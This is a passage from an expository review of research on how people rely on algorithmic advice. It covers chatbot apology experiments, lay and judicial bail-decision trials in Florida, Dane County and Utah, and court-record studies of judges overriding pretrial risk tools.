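Half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they were glad to have the explanation. But for the biased answer, the explanatory apology did no better than the bare one. Some participants took the remark about training data as an excuse or an attempt to shift blame. Accurately explaining the cause of an error can therefore make it less acceptable if the error also wrongs someone. A court could expect a similar response if it explained a biased score by pointing to biased arrest records.

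The explanations also differed in how useful they were. A user who knows that the chatbot ignored a time zone can check the time of the next reservation made from abroad, but knowing that it never verifies its answers gives the user reason to doubt every citation, including the replacement the chatbot offered Alice. Participants said they would be more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave the wrong time than after it made the biased suggestion or invented the citation.

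The study measured which apology people liked, not whether they went on to rely on the chatbot, and the two can differ. One participant said they would not have been angry about the invented citation, but would probably have stopped using the chatbot because "I would expect it to make a mistake again".

Ashktorab and colleagues review other ways to repair trust. People see a robot as more capable if it offers a plan to fix the error as well as an apology. Kim and Song found that human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents regained more by blaming their surroundings. If this applies to risk scores, officials could restore judges' trust by blaming late records rather than the tool. Late records might be the true cause, but the finding concerns what people will believe, and the records will keep producing wrong scores until the delays are fixed.

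### When an explained error deserves more tolerance

People seem most willing to accept an error when they hear a specific cause that does not sound like an excuse. Whether they should keep relying on the tool depends on what they can learn from the explanation about the next case.

The caseworker in the earlier example is right 65 per cent of the time on her own, and her tool is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose she learns that most of the tool's errors concern people who have lived in another state, whose records are incomplete. These people make up 20 of every 100 cases, and the tool is right in 8 of those 20 and in 72 of the other 80. If she decides the 20 cases herself and follows the tool in the rest, she can expect 13 + 72 = 85 correct decisions, compared with 80 if she always follows the tool and 65 if she stops using it.

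The explanation helps her make five more correct decisions in every 100 because she can recognise the affected cases in advance. If she is told only that some records are incomplete, she cannot tell which cases to decide herself, and she can still get at most 80 right. A vague explanation can also lead her to trust a poor tool, a danger that Dzindolet and colleagues found. If the tool is right only 55 per cent of the time and the same explanation persuades her to keep following it, she makes ten more mistakes in every 100 cases than she would alone.

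Under Bayes' rule, an explanation should not change anyone's estimate of a tool's accuracy if officials would offer it whether the tool was good or bad. "No tool can predict everyone's behaviour" is such an explanation, although it is true and may be a good reason not to blame the officials. A dated notice that a records link was down for two weeks and is now working can reasonably change that estimate, because it identifies the affected scores and gives users a reason to trust later ones.

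A court can also check an explanation against its own data. If missing out-of-state records cause the errors, the scores should predict misconduct less accurately for released defendants who have lived in other states than for those who haven't. If the scores do equally badly for both groups, the explanation is wrong, even if judges found it reasonable.

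## Randomised experiments on bail decisions, simulated and in court

The experiments on explanations mostly asked people about apartments, animals and speed dates, but other researchers have randomised advice about real criminal defendants. Some asked members of the public to read summaries of real cases and predict who would break the law again. Others gave working judges a risk tool's advice in some cases and withheld it in the rest, so any difference between the two sets of bail decisions came from the advice or from chance.

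### Members of the public with a tool's prediction

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), 103 people recruited online predicted whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. About three-quarters of the participants had served on a jury. They first answered based on the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. They then saw a tool's yes-or-no prediction, with a reminder that it was right 68 per cent of the time, and could change their answer. The researchers built this tool to be about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that Broward County's judges use.

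Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6 per cent), and their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent. Always following the tool would have raised it to 68 per cent. They had little reason to change most answers, because they already agreed with the tool in 72 per cent of cases. But when they disagreed with it, they usually kept their own answer, and the number of disagreements fell only from 1,458 to 1,168.

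The published totals give no sign that participants could tell the tool's good advice from its bad advice. Changing a yes-or-no prediction either corrects a mistake or makes one, so a gain of 1.4 percentage points from 390 changes means about 230 corrections and 160 new mistakes. Participants made 340 of the changes towards the advice and 50 away from it. They would have done equally well if they had picked the same number of answers to change in each direction at random.

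Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants departed from the advice more often when COMPAS gave a middling score. People can apparently recognise a borderline case, but they can't predict its outcome from that alone.

The researchers also report that advice had a stronger effect when it predicted no new crime. A simpler explanation is that there were more disagreements of this kind to begin with, because participants had predicted new crimes far more often than the tool did. Advice cut disagreements with the tool by 26 per cent (from 309 to 229) when it predicted a new crime, and by 18 per cent (from 1,149 to 939) when it predicted none. By this measure, participants were no more receptive to lenient advice than to harsh advice.

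### What feedback and payment changed

In a second study, 100 new participants learned after each case whether the defendant had committed another crime. The early advice was mostly right for one group of 20 and mostly wrong for another group of 20. Neither the feedback nor the order of the cases had a noticeable effect on people's predictions or on how often they changed them, even when the early advice was mostly wrong.

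This result conflicts with the betting experiments, in which people abandoned a model after seeing its forecasts, and with the speed-dating experiments, in which learning the outcomes increased reliance. One possible reason is that participants knew from the start that the tool was wrong about a third of the time, so its errors did not surprise them. The groups were also small, and reliance was already so low that it had little room to fall. Even if an early run of errors had halved the share of answers that people changed, the drop might not have been detectable in a group of 20.

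A third study added financial incentives, with which participants could earn or lose up to 50 pence on each prediction, under one of five schemes. In the table, the false positive rate is how often participants predicted a new crime for defendants who did not commit one. The false negative rate is how often they predicted no new crime for defendants who did commit one.

| What the scheme rewarded | Answers changed after advice | Final accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
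|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first study) | 7.6% | 61.6% | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Being right | 7.4% | 59.6% | 40.3% | 40.4% |
| Avoiding false positives | 6.0% | 61.1% | 30.2% | 48.3% |
| Avoiding false negatives | 8.6% | 58.4% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Agreeing with the tool (weak) | 13.8% | 61.3% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| Agreeing with the tool (strong) | 15.5% | 64.5% | 29.6% | 41.8% |

The penalties in the third and fourth rows work like the weights a judge gives to each kind of error when setting a threshold for release. When a correct answer earned 20 pence, a false positive cost 50 and a false negative cost 10, participants maximised their expected earnings by predicting a new crime only if they thought it more than 70 per cent likely. Swapping the two penalties lowered the threshold to 30 per cent. Even before seeing the tool's prediction, participants shifted their answers in the direction the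 payments encouraged, predicting new crimes 6.8 percentage points less often under the first scheme and 10.9 points more often under the second. But neither scheme significantly changed how often they revised an answer after seeing the prediction.

Paying people to agree with the tool increased their reliance on it. The group with the strong incentive to agree was also the most accurate, even compared with the group paid for being right, although each group had only 20 people. A judge who has to justify every override in writing also has an incentive to agree with the tool, even though courts don't pay judges to do so.

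### Seeing the tool's estimate before answering

In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 online participants each read about 25 felony defendants whom courts had released. They estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, giving a percentage instead of a yes or no. For 304 of the participants, the descriptions included an estimate from a tool that the researchers had built. The tool's AUC of 0.67 was similar to the PSA's.

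The researchers scored each prediction by subtracting the squared error from 1. If a participant estimated a 20 per cent chance of misconduct, the score was 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if the defendant complied and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if not. Participants earned more for higher scores and did best by reporting what they believed. To calculate the false positive rate, the researchers counted any estimate above 50 per cent as a prediction of misconduct.

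| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the tool's estimate improved people's predictions and closed more than half of the gap between their average score and the tool's. But 64 per cent of those who saw it still scored lower than the tool on the same defendants, and only 24 per cent scored higher. In a survey at the end, the ten people who said they had followed the tool completely had an average score of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the nine who said they had ignored it.

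The tool influenced these participants much more than the Florida tool influenced its users. On average, people who saw its estimate gave answers 61 per cent of the way from the answer people gave without it to the tool's figure. They could move part of the way towards that figure, which a yes-or-no answer does not allow. They also saw the estimate before answering, while the Florida participants had to answer first. If that order explains the difference, having judges answer before they see the tool's estimate would protect them from some of its errors but also lose some of its help.

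Participants could not judge how well they or the tool had done. The more confident they were, the lower they tended to score. Their ratings of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to its accuracy on the 25 defendants they had seen, and their ratings of its fairness were not significantly related to its fairness. Green and Chen conclude that it is unrealistic to expect judges to work out when to rely on such predictions. The experiment is a severe test, though, because the procedure, as described, did not include telling participants what each defendant went on to do, and without the outcomes they could not have known how accurate the tool had been. Participants were fairly good at judging how strongly the tool had influenced them.

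### Different effects by race

Green and Chen also tested whether people use the same tool differently for black and white defendants. When the tool's estimate was lower than the one people gave without it, it had the same influence for both groups. When it was higher, it moved people 68 per cent of the way for black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants. People who saw the tool's estimate also departed from it in different directions:

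| Prediction compared with the tool's estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| The same | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower | 29.2% | 37.2% |

These departures did not depend on race itself once the researchers controlled for other facts about the defendants. Participants raised their estimates for defendants with more arrests, more convictions or a missed court date, and the black defendants had more of these on average. The tool had already counted these facts, so raising the estimates because of them was not justified. Race did directly affect how strongly people followed the tool when its estimate was higher than their own would have been.

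The consequences were small compared with the overall benefit. When the tool's estimate was the higher one, it raised predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference was not quite statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant, but it was significant when they compared individual predictions. The tool also achieved a similar share of the possible improvement in predictions for both groups. Even so, the people who saw it had a false positive rate of 18.3 per cent for black defendants and 9.0 per cent for white defendants. An audit of the tool alone would miss anything its users add to such a gap.

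### The trial in Dane County

Lay participants have no experience of bail hearings, and their answers don't affect real defendants. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA on real decisions. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Nobody else knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into. In even-numbered cases, the judge had a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to produce them. In odd-numbered cases, the judge had only the police officer's statement and what the lawyers said.

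The trial assigned cases in this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed the first 12 months of cases, with a year of follow-up for each. They counted only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data, and the figures below come from their counts.

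| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it (standard error 2.0 points), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With the PSA available, the judge demanded cash more often when it recommended doing so and less often when it did not. These two changes almost cancelled out, so the judge demanded cash in about a quarter of cases whether or not the PSA was available.

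Opposite effects on women and men may also have cancelled out. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. With the PSA, the share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79 to 84 per cent, while the share of men fell from 74 to 72 per cent. Only about 400 of the cases involved women, so the rise for women could easily be due to chance.

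### Comparing mistakes that nobody can observe

To find out whether the PSA improved decisions, researchers have to count mistakes that the selective labels problem hides. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a mistake by what the person would have done on a signature bond. A judge makes a false negative error by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, and a false positive error by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed misconduct on a signature bond.

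With randomisation, the change in the number of false positives can be calculated from cases the court observed, even though the number itself remains unknown. The two groups of cases differ only by chance, so about the same share of people in each would comply on a signature bond. If that share is 70 in every 100, and the judge alone gives signature bonds to 52 of these 70, the other 18 are false positives. If the judge with the PSA gives signature bonds to 51 of them, 19 are false positives. The true share is unknown, but the difference is one false positive per 100 cases whatever the share is.

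The same calculation works with the counts that Imai and colleagues published. In each pair of numbers, the first is for cases in which the judge did not see the PSA, and the second is for cases in which the judge did. Changes are in percentage points of all cases.

| Outcome | Signature bond, then misconduct | Signature bond, no misconduct | Change in false negatives | Change in false positives |
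|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 218, 221 | 487, 484 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| New arrest | 211, 202 | 494, 503 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| New violent arrest | 36, 44 | 669, 661 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

All these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. But the estimates are imprecise. For missed court dates, the combined change in mistakes has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way in a simple comparison of the two groups.

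The method also assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge warned some defendants about their high scores, and the warning made them more careful to attend court, the comparison would be misleading.

### Why the tool alone did worse than the judge

The trial had no group in which the PSA made the decision, because law or custom in most courts requires a judge to make it. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still set limits on how such a group would have fared. Replacing the judge would have changed nothing in cases where the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation, so only the other cases matter, and the outcomes of many of those are known from the judge's own decisions.

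Without seeing the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds in 195 cases where it would have recommended cash. The court could observe what these people did after release. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of them were arrested for a violent crime. Requiring cash in all 195 cases, as the PSA would have recommended, would have avoided 15 false negatives but added 180 false positives, a net increase of 165 mistakes.

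In another 89 cases, the judge demanded cash and the PSA would have recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows whether these people would have been violent on a signature bond. If none of them had been, the PSA would have avoided 89 mistakes but still made 76 more than the judge. If all of them had been, it would have made 254 more. The true difference is between 76 and 254, so in this example the PSA would have made more mistakes than the judge.

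Using the real outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and violent arrests, whether or not the judge could see the PSA. The extra mistakes tended to be false positives. Replacing the judge with a large language model also led to worse decisions.

The PSA's recommendations produced more false positives than the judge's decisions largely because they were harsher. In the cases where the judge did not see the PSA, it recommended cash bail in 36 per cent and the judge demanded it in 25 per cent. Most people comply on a signature bond, so demanding cash more often will usually produce more false positives. The harshness comes from Dane County's matrix, which the county could revise without changing the scores.

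The comparison also counts both kinds of mistake equally. In the example, the PSA's advice in the 195 cases adds 12 false positives for each false negative it avoids. A county that considered a violent crime more than 12 times as serious as a needless demand for cash bail would prefer that advice to the judge's decisions. The finding that the tool did worse therefore depends on how heavily each mistake is weighted, and does not prove that the scores were poor predictions.

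### A second trial, in Utah

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report on a further trial of the PSA in four Utah counties: Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan. They analysed 9,855 cases, again using only each person's first arrest in the study period. The trial randomised defendants instead of cases, so a person who was arrested again stayed in the same group. It left out some people with records from other states because Utah's software could not read them.

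Utah's judges made the first bail decision online from a written file. The file contained the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history the judge chose to look up and, for half of the defendants, the PSA. There was no hearing at which the defendant or a lawyer could speak, so the judges had less private information than the judge in Dane County. One might expect them to rely more on a tool as a result.

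Here the judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When they did not have the PSA, they released about 18 per cent of defendants without cash bail, although it would have recommended this for about 66 per cent. When they had it, they released about 24 per cent without cash bail. Almost all of the increase came from cases in which the PSA recommended such release, where the share rose from 20 to 28 per cent. In the other cases, the share was about 15 per cent with or without the PSA.

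The PSA therefore affected the average decision in Utah, though judges still required cash bail from most of the people it recommended releasing. Both trials used the same scores, but the advice was harsher than the judge's own decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges' in Utah. How the advice compares depends on the local matrix and the local judges.

To judge whether the change was an improvement, Imai and colleagues argue that one must also ask what cash bail achieves. They divide defendants into four types:

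| Type | Arrested again if released without bail? | Arrested again if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A risk score does not separate preventable cases from hopeless ones, because both types are arrested again if released. The method used for Dane County doesn't separate them either, and counts cash bail as correct for both. But in a hopeless case, cash bail takes the defendant's money or liberty without preventing a new arrest. A "triage score" would estimate how likely a defendant is to belong to each of the four types, so that a court could weight the types differently. The paper sets out the theory for such a score but does not build one for courts to use.

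Randomisation alone is not enough to estimate the effects of cash bail. The researchers must also assume that, among defendants with the same information on file, a judge's choice of bail is unrelated to how the defendant would behave. This is more plausible in Utah than in a court with live hearings, because the researchers had the same written material as the judges. They used a language model to turn the officers' statements into numbers for the analysis.

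The more harmful one considers cash bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA. For some combinations of assumed harms, the data do not show whether judges did better with or without it. To see why the harm of cash bail matters, suppose that the PSA leads judges to release five more people in every 100 without bail, and that one of the five commits a crime that cash bail would have prevented. The PSA is then an improvement if five demands for cash do more harm than one crime.

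### One judge, and cases that affect each other

Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in the Dane County trial. Its 1,891 cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about that judge but very little about how judges differ. Both court trials also tested the same tool, and a judge might react quite differently to a tool that gives reasons or to one that errs in other cases.

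Raji and Liu's main concern is that showing the PSA in one case may affect the judge's decisions in others, which the standard analysis assumes does not happen. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases may learn which facts lead to high scores and apply that knowledge when the PSA is not shown. Decisions made with and without the PSA would then look more alike than they should. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might instead ignore the PSA even when it is shown.

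The paper uses three models of a judge's responsiveness, which is the chance that the judge follows advice that contradicts the decision they would otherwise make. In one model, responsiveness rises as the judge sees the tool in a larger share of cases. In another, it falls as the tool flags more people as high risk, because the judge has a limited capacity to act on warnings. In the "low trust" model, it falls as the judge sees the tool make more errors.

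The first of these models shows how a trial could underestimate an effect. Suppose responsiveness is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of cases in which the judge sees the tool. Responsiveness is then 0.4 in a trial that shows the tool in half of all cases, and 0.6 in a court that shows it in every case. If following every recommendation would raise the use of cash bail by 10 percentage points, the trial would measure a rise of 4 points, but full adoption would produce a rise of 6. Under the limited-capacity model, the trial overestimates the effect.

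Only the low-trust model concerns errors. Raji and Liu simulated it with the Dane County data by dividing the cases among imaginary judges and using a formula to decide which recommendations the judges followed. They then replaced some wrong recommendations with right ones. The imaginary judges responded less when the advice was less accurate, which made the tool's measured effect smaller.

Raji and Liu assume that judges respond in this way, and their simulation is not evidence that they do. They cite other research in support, such as work on hospital staff who tired of false alarms about sepsis. The formula also requires a judge to learn the outcome of each case before deciding the next, and Raji and Liu acknowledge that it cannot be applied as written to bail, where outcomes come late or never. The lay participants in Florida learned every outcome immediately, and those who began with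 mostly wrong advice were no less responsive than the others.

Raji and Liu note that the Dane County researchers tested for effects of one case on another and found none that were statistically significant. They reply that the test compared different orders of cases, but the judge would see the PSA in about half of the cases in any order, so the test could not detect a reaction to the overall share of cases with a PSA. A better design would randomise judges, giving some the PSA in every case and others in none. This requires many judges, because with only two, any difference in decisions might come from the judges themselves.

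### What an average effect near zero can hide

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. "Modest" can describe quite different reactions, as the agreement figures show. The last column gives the share of disagreements that disappeared when people saw the advice.

| | Agreement without advice | Agreement with advice | Disagreements removed |
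|---|---|---|---|
| Lay participants, Florida files | 71.7% | 77.3% | 20% |
| Judge, Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% | 19% |
| Judges, Utah | 42.3% | 48.3% | 10% |

Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points in all three settings, although the tasks and tools differed. In Utah, nearly all of the changes were towards release, so the average decision shifted. The Dane County judge's decisions changed in both directions, which left the average the same. An average effect near zero therefore does not prove that a judge ignored the tool.

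The Dane County trial is also weak evidence that the advice was useless. Seeing the PSA led the judge to agree with it in about 53 more of the 948 cases in which it was shown. If all 53 agreements had corrected a mistake about a missed court date, the combined rate of mistakes would have fallen by 5.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of a simple comparison. The trial could therefore have failed to detect a benefit even if the judge had changed decisions only when the PSA was right.

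The average provides almost no evidence about how judges view a tool's errors. The judge in Dane County departed from about a quarter of the recommendations on the printout. Those overrides could reflect distrust after earlier mistakes, facts that came up at the hearing, or a belief that the county's matrix was too strict for people who would probably come to court anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that there is little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse, and estimating this requires larger sets of court records.

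Unlike the laboratory experiments, the two trials did not vary how accurate the PSA was or which cases it got wrong. To measure how judges react to errors, researchers would need to know when a judge learned that someone with a low score had been arrested again. They could then compare how often that judge followed the next few recommendations with the rate among judges who had received no such news.

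## Court records on whether overrides correct errors or add them

The Dane County trial was too small to show whether the judge's overrides did any good. Court records cover far more cases and judges. Researchers have used them to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if judges had followed a tool instead of overriding it, even though nobody can observe how a jailed person would have behaved if released.

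### A benchmark from simulated decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions with a machine learning algorithm's predictions. In simulations, jailing defendants in order of predicted risk reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the detention rate, or reduced detention by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime.

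These gains were possible because the judges and the algorithm disagreed about who was risky. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent missed court and 62.7 per cent had a new arrest. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from every level of predicted risk rather than starting with the riskiest defendants. If they had gone by predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2 per cent as many people.

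The simulations replace the judge with the algorithm. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) points out that most studies of this kind implicitly make this assumption, although in practice people usually keep the final decision. A judge who sees a tool's advice might catch its mistakes and do better than the tool alone, or might override it in the wrong cases and lose much of the gain from using it.

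### Comparing a judge with a tool at the same release rate

Misconduct rates after overrides can be a misleading measure of whether the overrides were correct. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 29 per cent of the people released against the tool's advice committed misconduct, compared with 14 per cent of those released on its advice. This does not show that the lenient overrides were mistakes, because the tool had correctly rated the first group as riskier. Even if judges had released only the safest people in the high-scoring group, 29 per cent of them could still have committed misconduct.

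Angelova and colleagues instead ask how the tool would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as the judge. At equal release rates, as explained earlier, any difference in misconduct must come from how the two rank defendants. The effect of a judge's overrides is therefore

Δ = M_judge − M_tool

where each *M* is the share of released people who commit misconduct, and the judge and the tool release equal numbers. If Δ is positive, the overrides add more errors than they correct.

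Court records give M_judge directly but not M_tool, because the judge jailed some of the people the tool would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimate M_tool by comparing judges. Bail judges in the city work rotating shifts, so chance largely determines which judge sees a defendant arrested at a given time and place, and every judge should see about the same mix of people. The results for a judge who releases everyone with a low score therefore show how the whole low-scoring group behaves, including people a stricter judge would have jailed. If no judge is that lenient, the researchers draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent.

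In an invented example, 80 of every 100 defendants have scores low enough for the tool to release them. Judge A releases 80 per cent of these low scorers, and 12 per cent of the people she releases commit misconduct. Judge B releases 90 per cent of them and has a misconduct rate of 12.5 per cent. A line through the two points reaches 13 per cent when everyone goes home, so that is M_tool at a release rate of 80 per cent. Suppose that the same procedure, applied to defendants with any score, gives 15 per cent. That is the rate a court would get by choosing whom to release at random. Two more judges, C and D, each release 80 of every 100 defendants:

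| Who chooses the 80 people to release (invented figures) | Misconduct rate among them | People who commit misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 13% | 10.4 |
| Random choice | 15% | 12.0 |
| Judge C | 16% | 12.8 |
| Judge D | 11% | 8.8 |

Judge C's overrides raise the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points, and she would do better by choosing at random. Judge D's overrides lower it by 2 points, and he and the tool together do better than the tool alone, even though both judges may override it equally often.

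The method assumes that the line is accurate and that judges are trying to release the people least likely to commit misconduct. It does not assume, as many older methods in effect do, that judges are equally good at this. Most of the estimate's precision comes from comparing judges. If Angelova and colleagues had considered only the best and worst ways the jailed defendants could have behaved, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

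### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues published their study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The details below come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main findings. They analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city had built a tool that gave each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6.

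Judges paid attention to the advice. Where it changed from "release" to "detain", the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points. But they also overrode it in 18 per cent of all cases, and in more than half of those where it recommended detention:

| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Judge followed it | Judge overrode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 31,992 | 88% | 12% |
| Detain | 5,863 | 46% | 54% |

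Some of these overrides did not depend on the judge alone. The researchers counted people as released if they left jail at any point before trial, including by paying cash bail, and as detained if they could not pay. Of the people released against the tool's advice, 82 per cent had paid bail. A judge who set a high bail hoping to keep a defendant in jail would appear to have released him if his family paid it.

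On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 15 per cent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent of the judges did better than the tool, 90 per cent did worse than the tool, and 69 per cent did worse than random release.

A judge who jailed people for reasons unrelated to risk would only match random release. To do worse, she would have to jail people who are safer than average. Cash bail can lead to this, because it frees risky defendants who have money and holds safe ones who don't. If the judges had all jailed the riskiest people first, the more lenient judges would also have had higher misconduct rates, but the rates hardly varied with leniency. Similarly, Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges drew their extra detainees from every level of risk.

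Among the people judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. Using their comparison with chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if judges had released everyone. By these figures, jailing people still prevented some misconduct, because judges released only 83 per cent of defendants. About 13.2 of every 100 defendants were released and committed misconduct, compared with 14.7 if all 100 had been released.

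### One firm finding and one fragile one

The two claims about the judges, that most do worse than the tool and that most do worse than chance, do not have equal support. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with different methods, kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
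| Curved line instead of a straight one | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| White defendants | 92% | 86% |
| Non-white defendants | 80% | 44% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |
| Defendants aged 26 or older | 90% | 82% |

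At least three-quarters of judges did worse than the tool in every row. The share who did worse than chance ranges from 20 to 92 per cent, and even the main estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. For missed court dates, most judges appear to have done better than chance.

The claim about chance is fragile because a tool can do only slightly better than random release when so many defendants are released. If judges had followed all the recommendations, they would have released 84.5 per cent of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 per cent. Releasing the same number at random would have given a rate of 14.7 per cent. The difference is only 0.9 percentage points, so a small error in either rate can change whether many judges appear to do better or worse than random release.

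The tool these judges overrode was also a simple points system. Angelova and colleagues used Kleinberg and colleagues' approach to train a more complex algorithm on the same facts. This algorithm lowered the misconduct rate by a further 0.4 percentage points on average and outperformed 95 per cent of judges.

### How far 62 judges can support this

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the 62 judges do worse than the tool, which leaves about six who do better. They cannot say with confidence which six, because their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. Instead, they use a statistical model to estimate how many judges would still beat the tool after allowing for luck. The 90 per cent figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share could plausibly be 80 per cent or nearly 100.

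To study what good judges do, the researchers still had to sort individual judges by skill. They called a judge low-skill if the probability that the judge did worse than the tool was at least 90 per cent, and high-skill otherwise. A judge with an 85 per cent chance of doing worse than the tool therefore counts as high-skill. The high-skill group decided about a fifth of the cases and is probably larger than the 10 per cent of judges who beat the tool.

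The high-skill judges as a group had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points above it. Some of this gap may be luck, because the researchers used the same outcomes to form the groups and to compare them. But differences in skill seem to persist. Angelova and colleagues split the cases of 54 judges into an earlier and a later half. Judges predicted from the earlier cases to be 1 point worse than the tool were, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later ones (standard error 0.27).

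A court could not easily identify the better judges in advance. They overrode the tool about as often as the others, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides alone. Experience, gender, race, political party and a law degree did not significantly predict skill either. Of eight characteristics, only being a former police officer showed a clear result. Former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the other characteristics.

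### What helped some judges and misled others

The high-skill and low-skill judges treated the facts in the tool's formula in much the same way. Both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole than other people with the same score, although the score already took this into account. To see how much such habits mattered, Angelova and colleagues built a model that used the tool's inputs to predict whom each group would release. If the judges had followed their habits consistently, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. In fact, the high-skill judges did better than this and the low-skill judges did worse, because of factors outside the formula.

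Most of the information the formula left out was on the same report as the scores. Judges in this city generally decided before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report showed whether a defendant was homeless or had a telephone, described the charge in detail, and sometimes included a warning from a pretrial officer. "Private information" here therefore means mainly facts that the tool did not use, and includes very little of a judge's impression of the defendant.

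Low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with an out-of-state address than an otherwise similar defendant, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges. Low-skill judges also gave more weight to a missing telephone number. Neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. A charge of violence against an adult and the officers' warnings did predict it, but low-skill judges gave these less weight than the other judges did. Overrides based on an address fail one of the tests for a justified correction, which is that the fact must be associated with higher or lower rates of misconduct among people with the same record.

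These habits explain only a little of the difference. In the researchers' model, the low-skill judges' predictable use of the tool's inputs accounts for 0.7 of their 3.5 extra points of misconduct, or 1.0 when the model includes the other facts coded from the reports. The rest is inconsistency or a response to something the researchers did not code. The high-skill judges' advantage is even harder to trace to particular facts, so the study provides better evidence that useful private information exists than of what that information is.

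High-skill and low-skill judges also attached different conditions to release. Among defendants with the same risk score, low-skill judges were 10 percentage points more likely to set cash bail. High-skill judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision, 9 points more likely to order treatment for drug or alcohol use, and 7 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim. These differences make it less clear that high-skill judges were better at prediction. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she predicts misconduct no better than the tool does.

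Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to require money for release. High-skill judges were more likely to stress mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while low-skill judges were more likely to stress demographic facts, especially race. Only 28 judges answered, and both differences were close to the threshold of statistical significance. The answers are consistent with the pattern of conditions in the court records, but there are too few for a court to base judges' training on.

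### After another defendant's crime

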